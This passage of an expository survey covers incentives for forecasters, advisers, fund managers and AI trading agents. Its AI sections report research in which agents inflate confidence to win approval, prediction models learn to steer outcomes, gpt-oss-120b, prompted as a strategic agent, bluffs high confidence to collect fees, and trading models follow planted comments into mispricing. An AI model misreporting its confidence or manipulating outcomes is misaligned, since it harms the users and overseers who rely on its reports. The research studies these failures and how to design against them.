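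Trading often avoids the problem, because a client who decides against a share can still look up its price a month later. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for such advice that values the recommended action at the observed outcome, whether or not the client took that action. This works as long as the client's order would not have moved the price, which is reasonable to assume for a small order in a widely traded share. The agent may still have its own reasons for wanting the trade to go ahead.

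### Approval as a second reward

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that reports its confidence in a proposed action and needs the principal's approval to carry it out. The principal cannot use Boutilier's deduction, because the agent has no budget and someone else has already fixed its score, for example during training. The principal can only decide which reports to approve.

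For example, an agent proposes to buy 1,000 contracts at 60 cents each, and each contract pays $1 if an event happens. The client gains $400 if it happens, loses $600 if it doesn't, and gets nothing from refusing. The break-even probability is therefore 0.6, and the client wants to approve the purchase exactly when the agent believes the chance is higher than that. An agent that believes p and reports r has a payoff of

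γ × (chance of approval) − β × (r − p)²,

where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight it puts on accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β affects its choice. A ratio of 0.04 means that the agent would accept a Brier score 0.04 worse in return for approval, the equivalent of $20 under the $500 contract.

If the client approves every report of 60% or more, an agent that believes 45% loses 0.15² = 0.0225 by reporting 60%, which is less than the 0.04 it gains from approval. Agents benefit from inflating their reports as long as the gap is smaller than √0.04 = 0.2, so every agent with a belief above 40% gets approved. The client can fix this by raising the threshold by the same 0.2, to 80%. An agent that believes exactly 60% is then indifferent between reporting honestly and claiming 80%. Agents with beliefs between 60% and 80% all report 80%, while those below 60% would lose more by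 claiming 80% than they would gain from approval.

| Agent's belief | Report if the bar is 60% | Client's decision | Report if the bar is 80% | Client's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | refuse | 35% | refuse |
| 45% | 60% | approve | 45% | refuse |
| 55% | 60% | approve | 55% | refuse |
| 65% | 65% | approve | 80% | approve |
| 90% | 90% | approve | 90% | approve |

If agents' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the higher bar earns the client $80 per request on average and the lower one $60. The higher bar's position doesn't depend on that spread, so the client doesn't need to know how many proposals are good.

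The client cannot get both honest reports and the right approvals from this arrangement. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that, as long as a workable bar exists, the client's best approval rule always makes some agents misreport. Suppose the client instead approves each request with a probability equal to the report. Every agent away from the extremes then inflates its report by 2 percentage points, which the client could subtract. But an agent whose true estimate is 40% gets approval 42% of the time, and one whose estimate is 90% is still turned down 8% of the time. To separate good proposals from bad ones, the client has to make the chance of approval rise sharply at some point, which gives agents just below that point a reason to exaggerate.

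The approval rate can also rise gradually. In this example, the client could approve no reports below 70%, all reports above 80%, and a steadily growing share in between, with the same result. Lovén and Tarkoma calculated the minimum slope, which here is 10 percentage points of approval for each point of reported confidence. A slightly gentler slope does little harm, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

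#### What the client must know

To set the bar, the client needs the break-even probability, the scoring rule and the ratio γ/β. The scoring rule matters because each rule penalizes exaggeration differently. Under the logarithmic score, the same break-even probability and ratio give a bar of about 73%. A client who used the Brier figure of 80% with the logarithmic score would turn away agents with beliefs between 60% and about 68%, even though their proposals are all worthwhile.

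The ratio is the hardest of the three to determine. If it is really 0.09, a bar of 80% lets through agents with beliefs as low as 50%. If it is 0.01, the same bar blocks good proposals from agents with beliefs between 60% and 70%. For an AI agent, the ratio depends on how its training weighed permission to act against accuracy, and Lovén and Tarkoma note that the overseer may have only an estimate. Their model also covers only a single decision with two outcomes and an agent that always picks its most profitable report. A trading agent makes many requests and can learn from earlier answers.

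If approval is valuable enough, no bar will keep out every agent below break-even. With the Brier score, the most an agent at break-even can lose by exaggerating is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which happens when it reports 100%. When the ratio is higher than that, some agents below break-even will report 100% to get approval. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest approving only reports of 100%, and only some of those, which reduces the expected gain from exaggerating. At a ratio of 0.25, approving 64% of them keeps out everyone below break-even.

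This precision can be expensive, because the client also turns down 36% of the good proposals. If beliefs are evenly spread, the client earns about $51 per request. It would earn $75 by approving every report of 100%, even though this would let in agents with beliefs from 50% upwards. Lovén and Tarkoma claim only that their rule is the best among rules that refuse everyone below break-even. With the logarithmic score, the client can always set a bar, because an agent that falsely claims certainty risks an unlimited loss.

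Inflated reports do no harm if the client uses them only to approve or refuse a trade, but they are dangerous if the client also treats them as probabilities when deciding how many contracts to buy. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, and an agent believes the probability is 62% but reports 80%. The Kelly rule would stake 5% of the client's wealth based on the agent's belief, but it stakes 50% based on the report. Averaging several agents' reports doesn't help if all of them have inflated their figures to reach the same approval threshold.

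### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A client who mainly wants a good decision can pay the adviser according to how the decision turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses an arrangement in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The client follows the recommendation and then pays according to the forecast and what happened. The simplest such payment is a fixed share of the client's result. Hudson credits their 2020 paper *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* with showing that such a share leads the expert to choose the best action.

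Suppose the company pays its forecaster $1,000 if the product it launches meets the target. Recommending A earns her $500 on average and recommending B earns her $250, so she recommends A. She no longer gains by steering the company towards the more predictable product.

But the company learns very little about A's chances. Her pay is the same whether she forecasts 50% or 95% for A, as long as her forecast for B is lower and the company launches A. The company therefore knows which product to launch but not how much stock to make. It must also put a value on the result, which Hudson points out is often difficult. And if B's supplier offers her more than $250 for recommending B, the share no longer protects the company.

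Boeken and colleagues showed how to get an honest probability for the chosen option as well. The company adds to the share a proper score too small to change the recommendation. If it knows that the two products' chances differ by more than 20 percentage points, it can add $200 × (1 − Brier score). Switching from A to B would cost the forecaster $250 of her share on average, and the score could make up at most $200 of that. Once she has recommended A, claiming 90% when she believes 50% costs her an average of 0.4² × $200, or $32.

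The company has to know the minimum difference in advance, and if the two options might be nearly equal, the added score must be close to zero. The added score also gives the forecaster no positive reason to forecast B honestly. Boeken and colleagues extended a result of Othman and Sandholm's to show that no score can provide such a reason when the client always takes the option that looks best.

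### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect events through people other than the client. If a well-known analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Suppose the chance of failure is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance the analyst announces. The only accurate forecast is then 50%, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 90% and improves the expected score to 0.10. Announcing 0% lowers the true chance to 10% and gives the same expected score of 0.10.

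An analyst paid by a proper score therefore has a reason to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict, whether that outcome is good or bad. In either case, her forecasts are also wrong by 10 percentage points even after they have influenced events. Hudson warns that the same incentive could arise in AI systems that make predictions. Training on past events doesn't directly reward influence, because the outcomes are already fixed. But a model might still learn to search for forecasts that score well, and start influencing events once people act on its output.

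A forecaster may even act to make her forecast come true. If she believes a project has a 10% chance of success and reports it, she expects to lose $45 of a $500 payment. If she secretly makes sure the project fails and reports 0%, she loses nothing. This danger is greatest when the forecaster also trades or manages the project. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions research on "principal-aligned" scores, which reward a forecaster for influencing events only in ways the principal would welcome.

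Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. Either forecast turns out wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each policy, predicting few cases with distancing and many without. Boeken and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition, which in this example is the government's policy. This requirement would not be met if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home whatever the government did.

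Conditional forecasts, however, bring back the problem of the option not taken. In another of their examples, traffic on Route A is hard to predict. A forecaster who falsely warns of a jam there sends all the drivers to Route B, where her forecast scores well, and nobody can test the warning. Depending on how drivers respond to forecasts, she may even score best by giving a false forecast for the route they take, if an honest one would have sent them to the less predictable route. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary score prevents this in general.

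Their alternative is to pay only for the (r − p)² part of the score, so that easier questions bring no advantage. This requires an estimate of p, which the client can get if the same forecast covers many occasions. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of delays on Route B at 60% each day, and delays occur on 10 of 25 days. The squared gap between 60% and the observed 40% is 0.04. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 / 24 = 0.01 to allow for chance leaves a penalty of 0.03. The forecaster gains nothing by sending drivers to the predictable route, but she is still not penalized for a false forecast about the empty one. The method needs at least two observations for each option that occurs, so the client cannot use it for a one-off decision such as a product launch.

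### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution works for one-off decisions but needs at least two forecasters. Each receives her own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the company towards a predictable product improves everyone's score, so it gives no one an advantage. The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues proposed for forecasting contests uses the same difference in scores to set its odds.

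In the product example, suppose there are two forecasters and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each product. If the first reports 20% for A and the second honestly reports 50%, the company launches A. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.34 and the second 0.25, so the first loses 0.09 of the stake to her rival. If she instead exaggerates B's chances from 25% to 60%, the company launches B and her honest rival beats her by 0.35², or about 0.12. If both report 20% for A, the company launches B and they tie, but either could gain by reporting honestly on A. Each forecaster faces an ordinary proper score because the size of the lead counts, unlike in a contest for a single prize.

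Hudson proved that the company chooses the best option in every equilibrium of this contest, and that no other kind of score that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike achieves this. Equally good forecasters earn nothing on average from the contest, so they would also need to be paid a flat fee to take part.

Hudson then tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on an ordinary score, with their influence on the decision included in the training, became very accurate about the actions taken. But their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the simulated client's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the client's results kept rising. It also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. When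 Hudson compared two different predictions from the same network, the zero-sum score reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. The experiment with differing predictions gives some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement, but only in a very simple setting. When forecasters honestly disagree, a company that always believes the more favourable forecast will tend to choose whichever product someone has overrated. With two forecasters, it can average the forecasts instead, and Hudson's result still holds. The contest also removes only the gain from the score. If both forecasters receive a commission when the company launches B, they still have a reason to recommend it, so the company must again estimate their stake and deduct it.

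## Forecasters and traders who depend on their reputation

Many forecasters and traders receive nothing for a good score. A bank's economist draws a salary, and a fund manager collects fees as long as clients stay. Both do well if people believe them and hire them again, so their income depends on what others think of their ability.

### The wish to look able

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify it before acting. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 model, the sender and receiver want different decisions. If a broker on commission calls every share a good buy, clients learn nothing from the phrase. Such messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

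*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who only wants the client to think she is well informed and doesn't care what the client decides. The client judges her by comparing her report with what happens, but this usually doesn't make her honest.

Suppose half of all analysts are able and read the evidence correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right only half the time. The analyst doesn't know which kind she is, so she expects her evidence to be right 70% of the time. If the client takes her report as honest, a correct one raises his belief that she is able from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%. Everyone initially puts the chance that a share will rise at 80%. Her evidence points to a fall, so she lowers her own estimate to 63%. A rise is still more likely, so she says that her evidence points to a rise. On average, the client will then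 put the chance that she is able at 47%, compared with 34% if she tells the truth.

The analyst would have said the same thing if her evidence had pointed the other way, so a client who understands her incentives learns nothing from her. In this example, she reports her evidence honestly only if the general view puts the probability between 30% and 70%. Outside that range she repeats what people already think, even though a client may most want to hear contrary evidence there.

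When forecasts can take any value, forecasters who depend on their reputation almost always have a reason to misreport. Suppose people expect inflation of 2%, the economist's own data point to 4%, and the two sources are equally reliable. Her best estimate is 3%. If the client expects her to report what her data show, she does best in a standard version of the model by reporting 3% instead of 4%, because an extreme figure suggests bad data. The client takes the 3% as what her data show, averages it with the 2%, and arrives at 2.5%. She moves her report towards the expected figure, unlike the contestants for a single prize in the section on paying for accuracy, who exaggerate.

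A client who knows about the shading cannot reverse it, because the economist would adjust to that too. In an earlier version of the theory, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), the expert could credibly convey only the direction of her information, not its strength. The client would learn that inflation is likely to exceed 2%, but not by how much. The expert gains nothing on average from this loss of information, because a client who reasons correctly will not, on average, raise his opinion of her.

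The direction of the bias depends on whether the client expects the expert's final estimate or her raw evidence, and on what the expert knows about her own ability. An expert who knows she is skilled has reason to hold stronger views than a less skilled one. If the client expects a final estimate, an expert may therefore exaggerate to appear well informed.

### Managers who copy each other

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) applied the same concern to investment managers who act one after another. They showed that a manager may imitate others and ignore useful information of his own to protect his reputation in the labour market. Their argument assumes that able managers each see part of the same truth, while poor managers see unrelated noise. Agreeing with a colleague is therefore a sign of ability, even when both turn out to be wrong. In her lecture slides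 *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) sums up the motive as sharing the blame.

Suppose half of managers are able. All able managers receive the same signal about an investment, and it is right 80% of the time. The others receive signals no better than a coin toss. The investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. The first manager gets a bad signal and declines to invest. The second gets a good one. If the market assumes that each manager follows his own signal, it will estimate the probability that the second manager is able as follows:

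| Result of his decision | He invests, alone | He declines, like the first manager |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 65% |
| Wrong | 13% | 46% |

The two signals cancel out, so the second manager thinks success and failure are equally likely. His expected reputation is 33% if he invests and 56% if he copies the first manager and declines, so he declines. Once the market realises that second managers always copy, it learns nothing from his copying and his reputation stays at 50%, which is still higher than 33%.

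If the investment gains $1.5 million when it succeeds and loses $1 million when it fails, his client forgoes an average of $250,000. The client also can't see that anything went wrong, because both managers declined the investment and the second appears to have reached his own opinion when he was only following the first.

In a 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying doesn't usually require related signals. Suppose signals are independent and everyone initially puts the chance of success at 60%. If the first manager's decision to invest reveals a good signal and the second manager has an equally strong bad one, the two signals cancel and the chance stays at 60%. The second manager invests because he expects success, just as the analyst above predicted a rise. The related signals in Scharfstein and Stein's model strengthen the incentive to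 copy, and they matter most when success and failure start out equally likely.

The comment also distinguishes this behaviour from *statistical herding*, in which people copy earlier investors because those investors' choices contain information. Someone investing her own money might sensibly do the same. A client who sees ten funds buy the same share therefore can't tell from the purchases alone whether the managers bought it out of fear for their jobs.

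If career concerns distort forecasts, forecasters' private information should still help predict the outcome after accounting for their forecasts. This would be the ideal test, but researchers rarely have access to that information. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, instead studied which analysts lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. With accuracy held constant, they were also more likely to lose them after forecasts far from the consensus, and their forecasts were usually closer to it. Staying close could simply mean that beginners know less and rightly rely on others. The job losses for bold forecasts of equal accuracy are harder to explain that way, and they give beginners an incentive to stay close to the consensus, as the theory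 assumes.

### An agent paid for each task

An experimenter can give a language model private information and then observe what it reports. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this with an agent that earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it. Lovén and Tarkoma studied an agent that also benefited from approval, but a scoring rule penalized it for exaggerating. The agent in *The Confidence Game* faces no scoring rule, so only its reputation discourages exaggeration.

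The game lasts two rounds, with one task in each. A completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort equivalent to 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. The agent has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one, and only the agent knows which kind it has. Delegating is better for the user than doing the task herself if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

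The agent reports either 85% or 15%. An honest agent reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, while other agents find only 20% easy. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or whether it is able, and she sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it.

Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If the user believes every report and an agent fails after reporting 85%, she assumes the task was one of the 15% of easy ones that go wrong and doesn't doubt the agent's honesty. A strategic agent with a hard task will therefore report 85%, take the fee and keep its reputation, which makes the user's belief false.

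The user may still delegate. Suppose half of agents are honest and, independently, half are able, so that half of all tasks are easy. In the last round, strategic agents no longer have a reputation to protect, so they all report 85%. Out of 100 tasks, the user hears 85% for all 50 easy ones and 25 of the hard ones. The chance of success after such a report is 62%, just high enough for her to delegate. If only 40% of agents were honest, the chance would be 59% and she would not delegate to anyone, including the honest agents.

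In the first round, a strategic agent with a hard task weighs the current fee against the next one. If its reputation would survive a failure, it always bluffs. If a failure would end the user's trust, bluffing earns the current fee but loses the next one 85% of the time. The agent then always bluffs if it puts more than about 46% of the total weight on the first round. A more patient agent bluffs some of the time. It can't stop altogether, because a user who expected no bluffing would forgive failures, and the agent would then bluff again.

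An agent can also do the opposite and report low confidence, so that the user does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Arghal and colleagues proved that this can happen in equilibrium only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. In many trades, this would not hide the agent's mistakes, because the price of a rejected share stays public, but the agent would still have a reason to bluff.

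### How a language model played

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly in 2025. The prompt set out the payoffs and asked for the report that would maximise the agent's total. It stated that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and it included the line "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY." It also gave the true chance of success, so the model could not overstate its chances by mistake. The model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report in each round before choosing one. Arghal and colleagues ran 4,000 trials, varying the user's starting beliefs and the weight on the first round.

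The model reported 85% on 56% of the hard tasks and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations of beliefs and weights. This was still less than the theory recommends. In the 16 combinations where the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time. Its written estimates suggest that it bluffed too little because it misjudged the user. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of it. Its reports were nearly always the best ones given these estimates.

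The bluffing rate depends on the wording of the prompt. Arghal and colleagues counted results from five versions of the same game. The 56% rate is the lowest, and the other four range from 62% to 86%. They excluded a sixth version, which didn't describe the user's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest agent must report the opposite of the truth.

They then tried real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being correct. They asked each question once on its own and once inside the game.

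| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The model was overconfident by about 10 percentage points before any fee was involved, and the game raised this to about 19. The increase came more from worse answers than from higher stated confidence, and Arghal and colleagues could not establish why the answers got worse. The third row matters most to a user, because a report helps her decide only if it differs between the tasks the agent will get right and those it will get wrong.

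### The cost to the user

The gains from delegation are how much more the user would earn with an honest agent than by doing everything herself. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who takes the model's reports at face value loses 68% of these gains. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffs would still suffer 71% of that loss, or about 48% of the gains. Learning to discount the reports could therefore recover about 20% of the gains.

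Discounting recovers so little because she still can't tell which tasks are hard. Suppose there are 100 tasks in a single round, half of them easy, and the agent is certainly strategic and bluffs at the measured rate. She gains 0.25 from each easy task she delegates and loses 0.45 on each bluffed one, for a total gain of about 12.3 on the easy tasks and a loss of 12.6 on the 28 bluffs. If she knows the bluffing rate, she works out that a report of 85% means a success rate just under 60%, and stops delegating. That avoids a small net loss, but with or without discounting, she misses the 12.5 she would have gained with an honest agent.

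The damage is smaller when a larger share of agents are able. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is better off with no agent unless at least 64% of them are able. Even if all of them are able, she still loses 36% of the possible gains.

These figures are calculated from the measured reporting rates, and no user lost anything. Arghal and colleagues assumed that every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task in the second round, which accounts for two-thirds of the trusting user's loss. For low-ability agents, they used the rates of a model that had been told it had high ability. In a smaller check with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it had low ability.

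A model told to maximise fees, and told that it is the strategic type, will misreport its confidence even when it knows the truth. Better calibration alone would not help a customer whose agent had such a goal. But the experiment gave the model this goal, and the results don't show that gpt-oss-120b, or any agent now trading for customers, has it when nobody supplies it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on users' approval could produce something similar, but they did not test this. A provider could supply the goal more directly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that it gives a model and that customers usually never see. Wording alone moved the bluffing rate by 30 percentage points, so a provider could raise the rate without retraining the model.

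### Similar trades with no career at stake

Language models can also trade alike when none of them has a reputation to protect. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its value. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to this gap and measured how closely what was left matched across the models.

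If each trader's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the average over N traders has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With a hundred independent traders, the variance would fall to about 0.0002, but with a hundred traders as alike as these models, it would fall only to slightly above 0.010.

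Remainders matched more closely between more capable models, as ranked by general tests unrelated to finance. Once capability was taken into account, models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. The evidence is thin, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models. The remainders also include sensible responses to price movements and analysts' views, so some of the similarity may arise only because better models use the same evidence equally well.

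Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds to see how similar behaviour among traders affects prices. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0) traded alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. The models saw the price, their own holdings and a shared, imperfect estimate of the value. The more models there were, the more closely the price followed the value. Acting alike helped in this case because the shared estimate was roughly right. With only models trading, the average error in the price was between 1.3 and 2.1, and it was smallest for the model that traded most heavily on gaps between the price and the estimate.

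In another set of runs, every model read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. With only models trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of them. The comments amounted to an instruction, and the models had no way to investigate the claim, so these runs show how far a shared falsehood can spread rather than how often one would succeed. Real markets also contain many assets, as well as traders who would profit from correcting the price.

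A client can reduce career-driven copying by changing what managers see or what they gain. If both managers in the earlier example had to commit before seeing each other's decision, the second would follow his own signal. A client can also promise to judge each manager on his own results, without penalizing him for deciding differently from the others. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that a suitable payment would restore honest reporting where forecasts can be checked.

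None of this would have changed the simulated market, where the models had no reputation and never saw one another's orders. Hiring agents from several companies wouldn't help much either, if the similarity between models depends on their capability rather than their provider. Varying the agents' inputs is more promising. A client with five agents could give them different news sources and have a separate program check any claim about a company's value against its accounts. Different cash limits would also help, because Ross and colleagues traced much of the similarity in their market to models that started with identical holdings and reached their limits at the same time. They leave open how to make models differ without making them worse. Each client has good reason to choose the most capable model available, even if the market would be safer with a wider mix.

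## Pay tied to trading profit

Neither a salary nor a reputation gives a fund manager a direct stake in the client's results, so many clients pay a share of the profit instead. But the manager may do no more research than before, and if he shares only in the gains, he can earn large fees from bets that are worth nothing to the client.

### Why a bigger share may not buy more research

Suppose a manager receives 20% of a position's gains and bears 20% of its losses. After researching a stock, he wants $1 million of personal exposure to it, so he buys $5 million of the stock for the fund. If the client cuts his percentage to 10%, he buys $10 million instead. Under either contract, he gains $80,000 if the stock rises 8% and loses the same amount if it falls 8%. The research is therefore worth the same to him, and the larger percentage gives him no extra reason to do it.

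Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, found that this kind of contract leads to a serious lack of effort. Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, found that measuring the manager against a market index doesn't help. Gómez and Sharma (2003), in *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints*, set out the mathematics for a manager who chooses between one risky asset and a safe one. If a is his dislike of risk, α his percentage, e his research effort and y what the research indicates, his best position is

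θ = e·y / (a·α).

Halving α doubles θ. Leaving aside the effort it takes, the research is worth ln(1 + e)/(2a) to him, a value that doesn't depend on α.

The percentage still affects the client because it determines how the client and the manager divide the risk. In the example, the client's own exposure rises from $4 million to $9 million. In this model, the client does best by choosing the percentage solely to divide the risk, which gives a manager who is twice as risk-averse as the client one third of the result. The manager then does less research than the client would ask for if the client could observe it, because he ignores its value to the client.

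The result depends on the strong assumptions that returns and research errors follow normal distributions, that the manager's appetite for risk doesn't change with his wealth, that his trades don't move prices, and that he can take a position of any size, including by borrowing or by *short-selling* (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall). The last assumption is false for most mutual funds. Gómez and Sharma cite a 2001 study that found about 70% of American mutual funds ruled out short-selling and more than 90% ruled out buying with borrowed money.

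A limit on positions restores the incentive. If the client in the example caps the position at $6 million, a manager with 10% can get only $600,000 of exposure, however good his research is. With 20% he can get the full $1 million, so strong findings are worth more to him. Gómez and Sharma proved that effort rises with the percentage under such a limit. In their calculations, the best percentage is higher than it would be for risk-sharing alone, and the difference shrinks as the limits are relaxed.

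Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2009), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, treat trading limits as an essential part of a good contract because they stop the manager from undoing the fee's incentives through his trades. They also find that a manager whose research is private needs an extra reward for acting on strong findings. Without it, he takes overly cautious positions, like the "closet indexers" who charge for active management while holding something close to the index. Stoughton had proposed solving this with pay that varies with the square of the return. Dybvig and colleagues dispute his claim that such contracts become nearly ideal when the client hardly minds risk, because his proof measures the remaining loss in a way that makes it look small.

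*Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) found that funds did better when their managers had explicit performance-based pay, especially if the pay depended on results over a longer period. However, better firms may be more likely to offer such contracts, so the comparison doesn't show that the pay caused the better results.

### Fees that rise with gains and ignore losses

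American law requires a mutual fund manager who earns a bonus for beating an index to accept a matching penalty for falling behind it. Hedge funds, which are private and lightly regulated, commonly charge 1% to 2% of assets each year plus 20% of gains, and their managers repay nothing after a loss. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) worked out how much a manager with no skill can earn from such a contract.

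Suppose a manager runs a fund of $100 million. He sells 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if an unlikely event happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in a stock index. The event has a 10% chance, so a fair price is $100,000 per contract and he collects $11.1 million. The fund then holds enough to pay every buyer. It has a 90% chance of gaining 11.1% and a 10% chance of losing nearly everything to the buyers, so its expected return is zero.

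A 20% fee on gains pays the manager $2.2 million in a good year and nothing in a bad one, for an average of $2 million a year. Since the bet breaks even on average, his clients lose an average of $2 million a year. If he repeats the bet every year for five years, he has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of five good years in a row, and his expected fees total $9.6 million, all at his clients' expense. Foster and Young's version adds 4% interest and a 2% management fee, which brings the expected total to more than $19 million.

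A real manager would probably use a less transparent strategy. In 2001 Andrew Lo of MIT described a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that insured investors against stock market crashes by selling put options, which pay their buyers if the market falls below a set level. Lo tested the strategy on past prices, and Econbrowser reports that it would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year. Those returns alone would not have shown an investor how much the fund could lose in a severe crash.

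Foster and Young cite a 2004 study by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik in which many hedge funds that trade shares had returns like those of a seller of crash insurance. This doesn't prove that the managers chose the pattern to earn fees. Some may have believed they had found bargains, though clients bear the same risk whatever the manager's motive.

### Why no fee schedule screens them out

The example above is one case of a general method. Suppose a skilled manager reliably ends each year with x times as much money as a safe investment would have produced (x is 1.10 for an extra 10%). An unskilled manager can sell options that match this return with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. Foster and Young calculated that such an imitator would match it for T years with probability 1/x^T.

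| Extra return each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager makes money. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly doesn't expose him sooner, because he can produce each day's smaller gain by taking a smaller risk of ruin.

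Until the fund collapses, an imitator collects the same fees as the skilled manager. Foster and Young proved that, under any contract that never requires the manager to pay, the imitator's expected fees are at least as large a percentage of the returns he delivers as the skilled manager's are. In their example, a $100 million fund charges a 2% management fee and a 20% performance fee, and safe investments yield 5%. Over ten years, a skilled manager who adds 10% a year earns over $80 million in fees, while an imitator can expect over $40 million.

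Making managers pay for losses can drive away skilled managers as well as imitators. Suppose the client asks for a $10 million deposit, which the manager forfeits if the fund collapses within five years. A skilled manager who can add 10% a year could have made an extra $6.1 million by investing the deposit himself, so he will want a fee above $6.1 million. An imitator gets the fee with probability 0.62 and loses the deposit with probability 0.38, so he also breaks even at a fee of $6.1 million. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore attracts the imitator.

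This last result assumes that the imitator is indifferent to risk and has $10 million to deposit. Foster and Young argue that a cautious imitator could spread his risk over several funds, each making a separate bet. The result also assumes that the skilled manager could earn the same return on his own money. If his methods work only with a large fund, he gives up less by making the deposit, and the client could choose a fee between the two thresholds that attracts him but not the imitator.

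Foster and Young concluded in the published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. The client needs to see the positions and understand the strategy. In the simple example, a list of the fund's positions would reveal the 111 contracts, but they warn that more complex versions could be hard to detect even in a detailed audit.

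#### Paying someone to prevent rare losses

Pay tied to results is also an expensive way to make an agent watch for rare dangers. *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) begins with a scientist who has a 1% chance of producing a valuable invention if she works hard and no chance if she doesn't. Working hard costs her the equivalent of £10,000, so a £1 million bonus for the invention is just enough to motivate her. The bonus costs the firm only £10,000 on average.

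Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of collapse each year unless its risk manager does £10,000 worth of careful work. If he gets a bonus whenever the bank survives, he collects it 99% of the time without doing the work. Doing the work raises his chance of a bonus by only one percentage point, so the bonus must be £1 million to make the work worthwhile to him, and the bank must pay it every year it survives. Noe and Young expect many firms to skimp on such work and accept the risk. A customer who pays a trading agent's provider a percentage of profits has the same problem, since a provider that never checks for rare failures will usually collect the same reward as one that does.

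### When one-sided pay makes managers more cautious

A fee on gains resembles an option on the fund, and an option is worth more when the value of the fund varies more, so a manager can make his fee more valuable by taking more risk. But Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, showed that a manager who dislikes risk will not take as much of it as he can.

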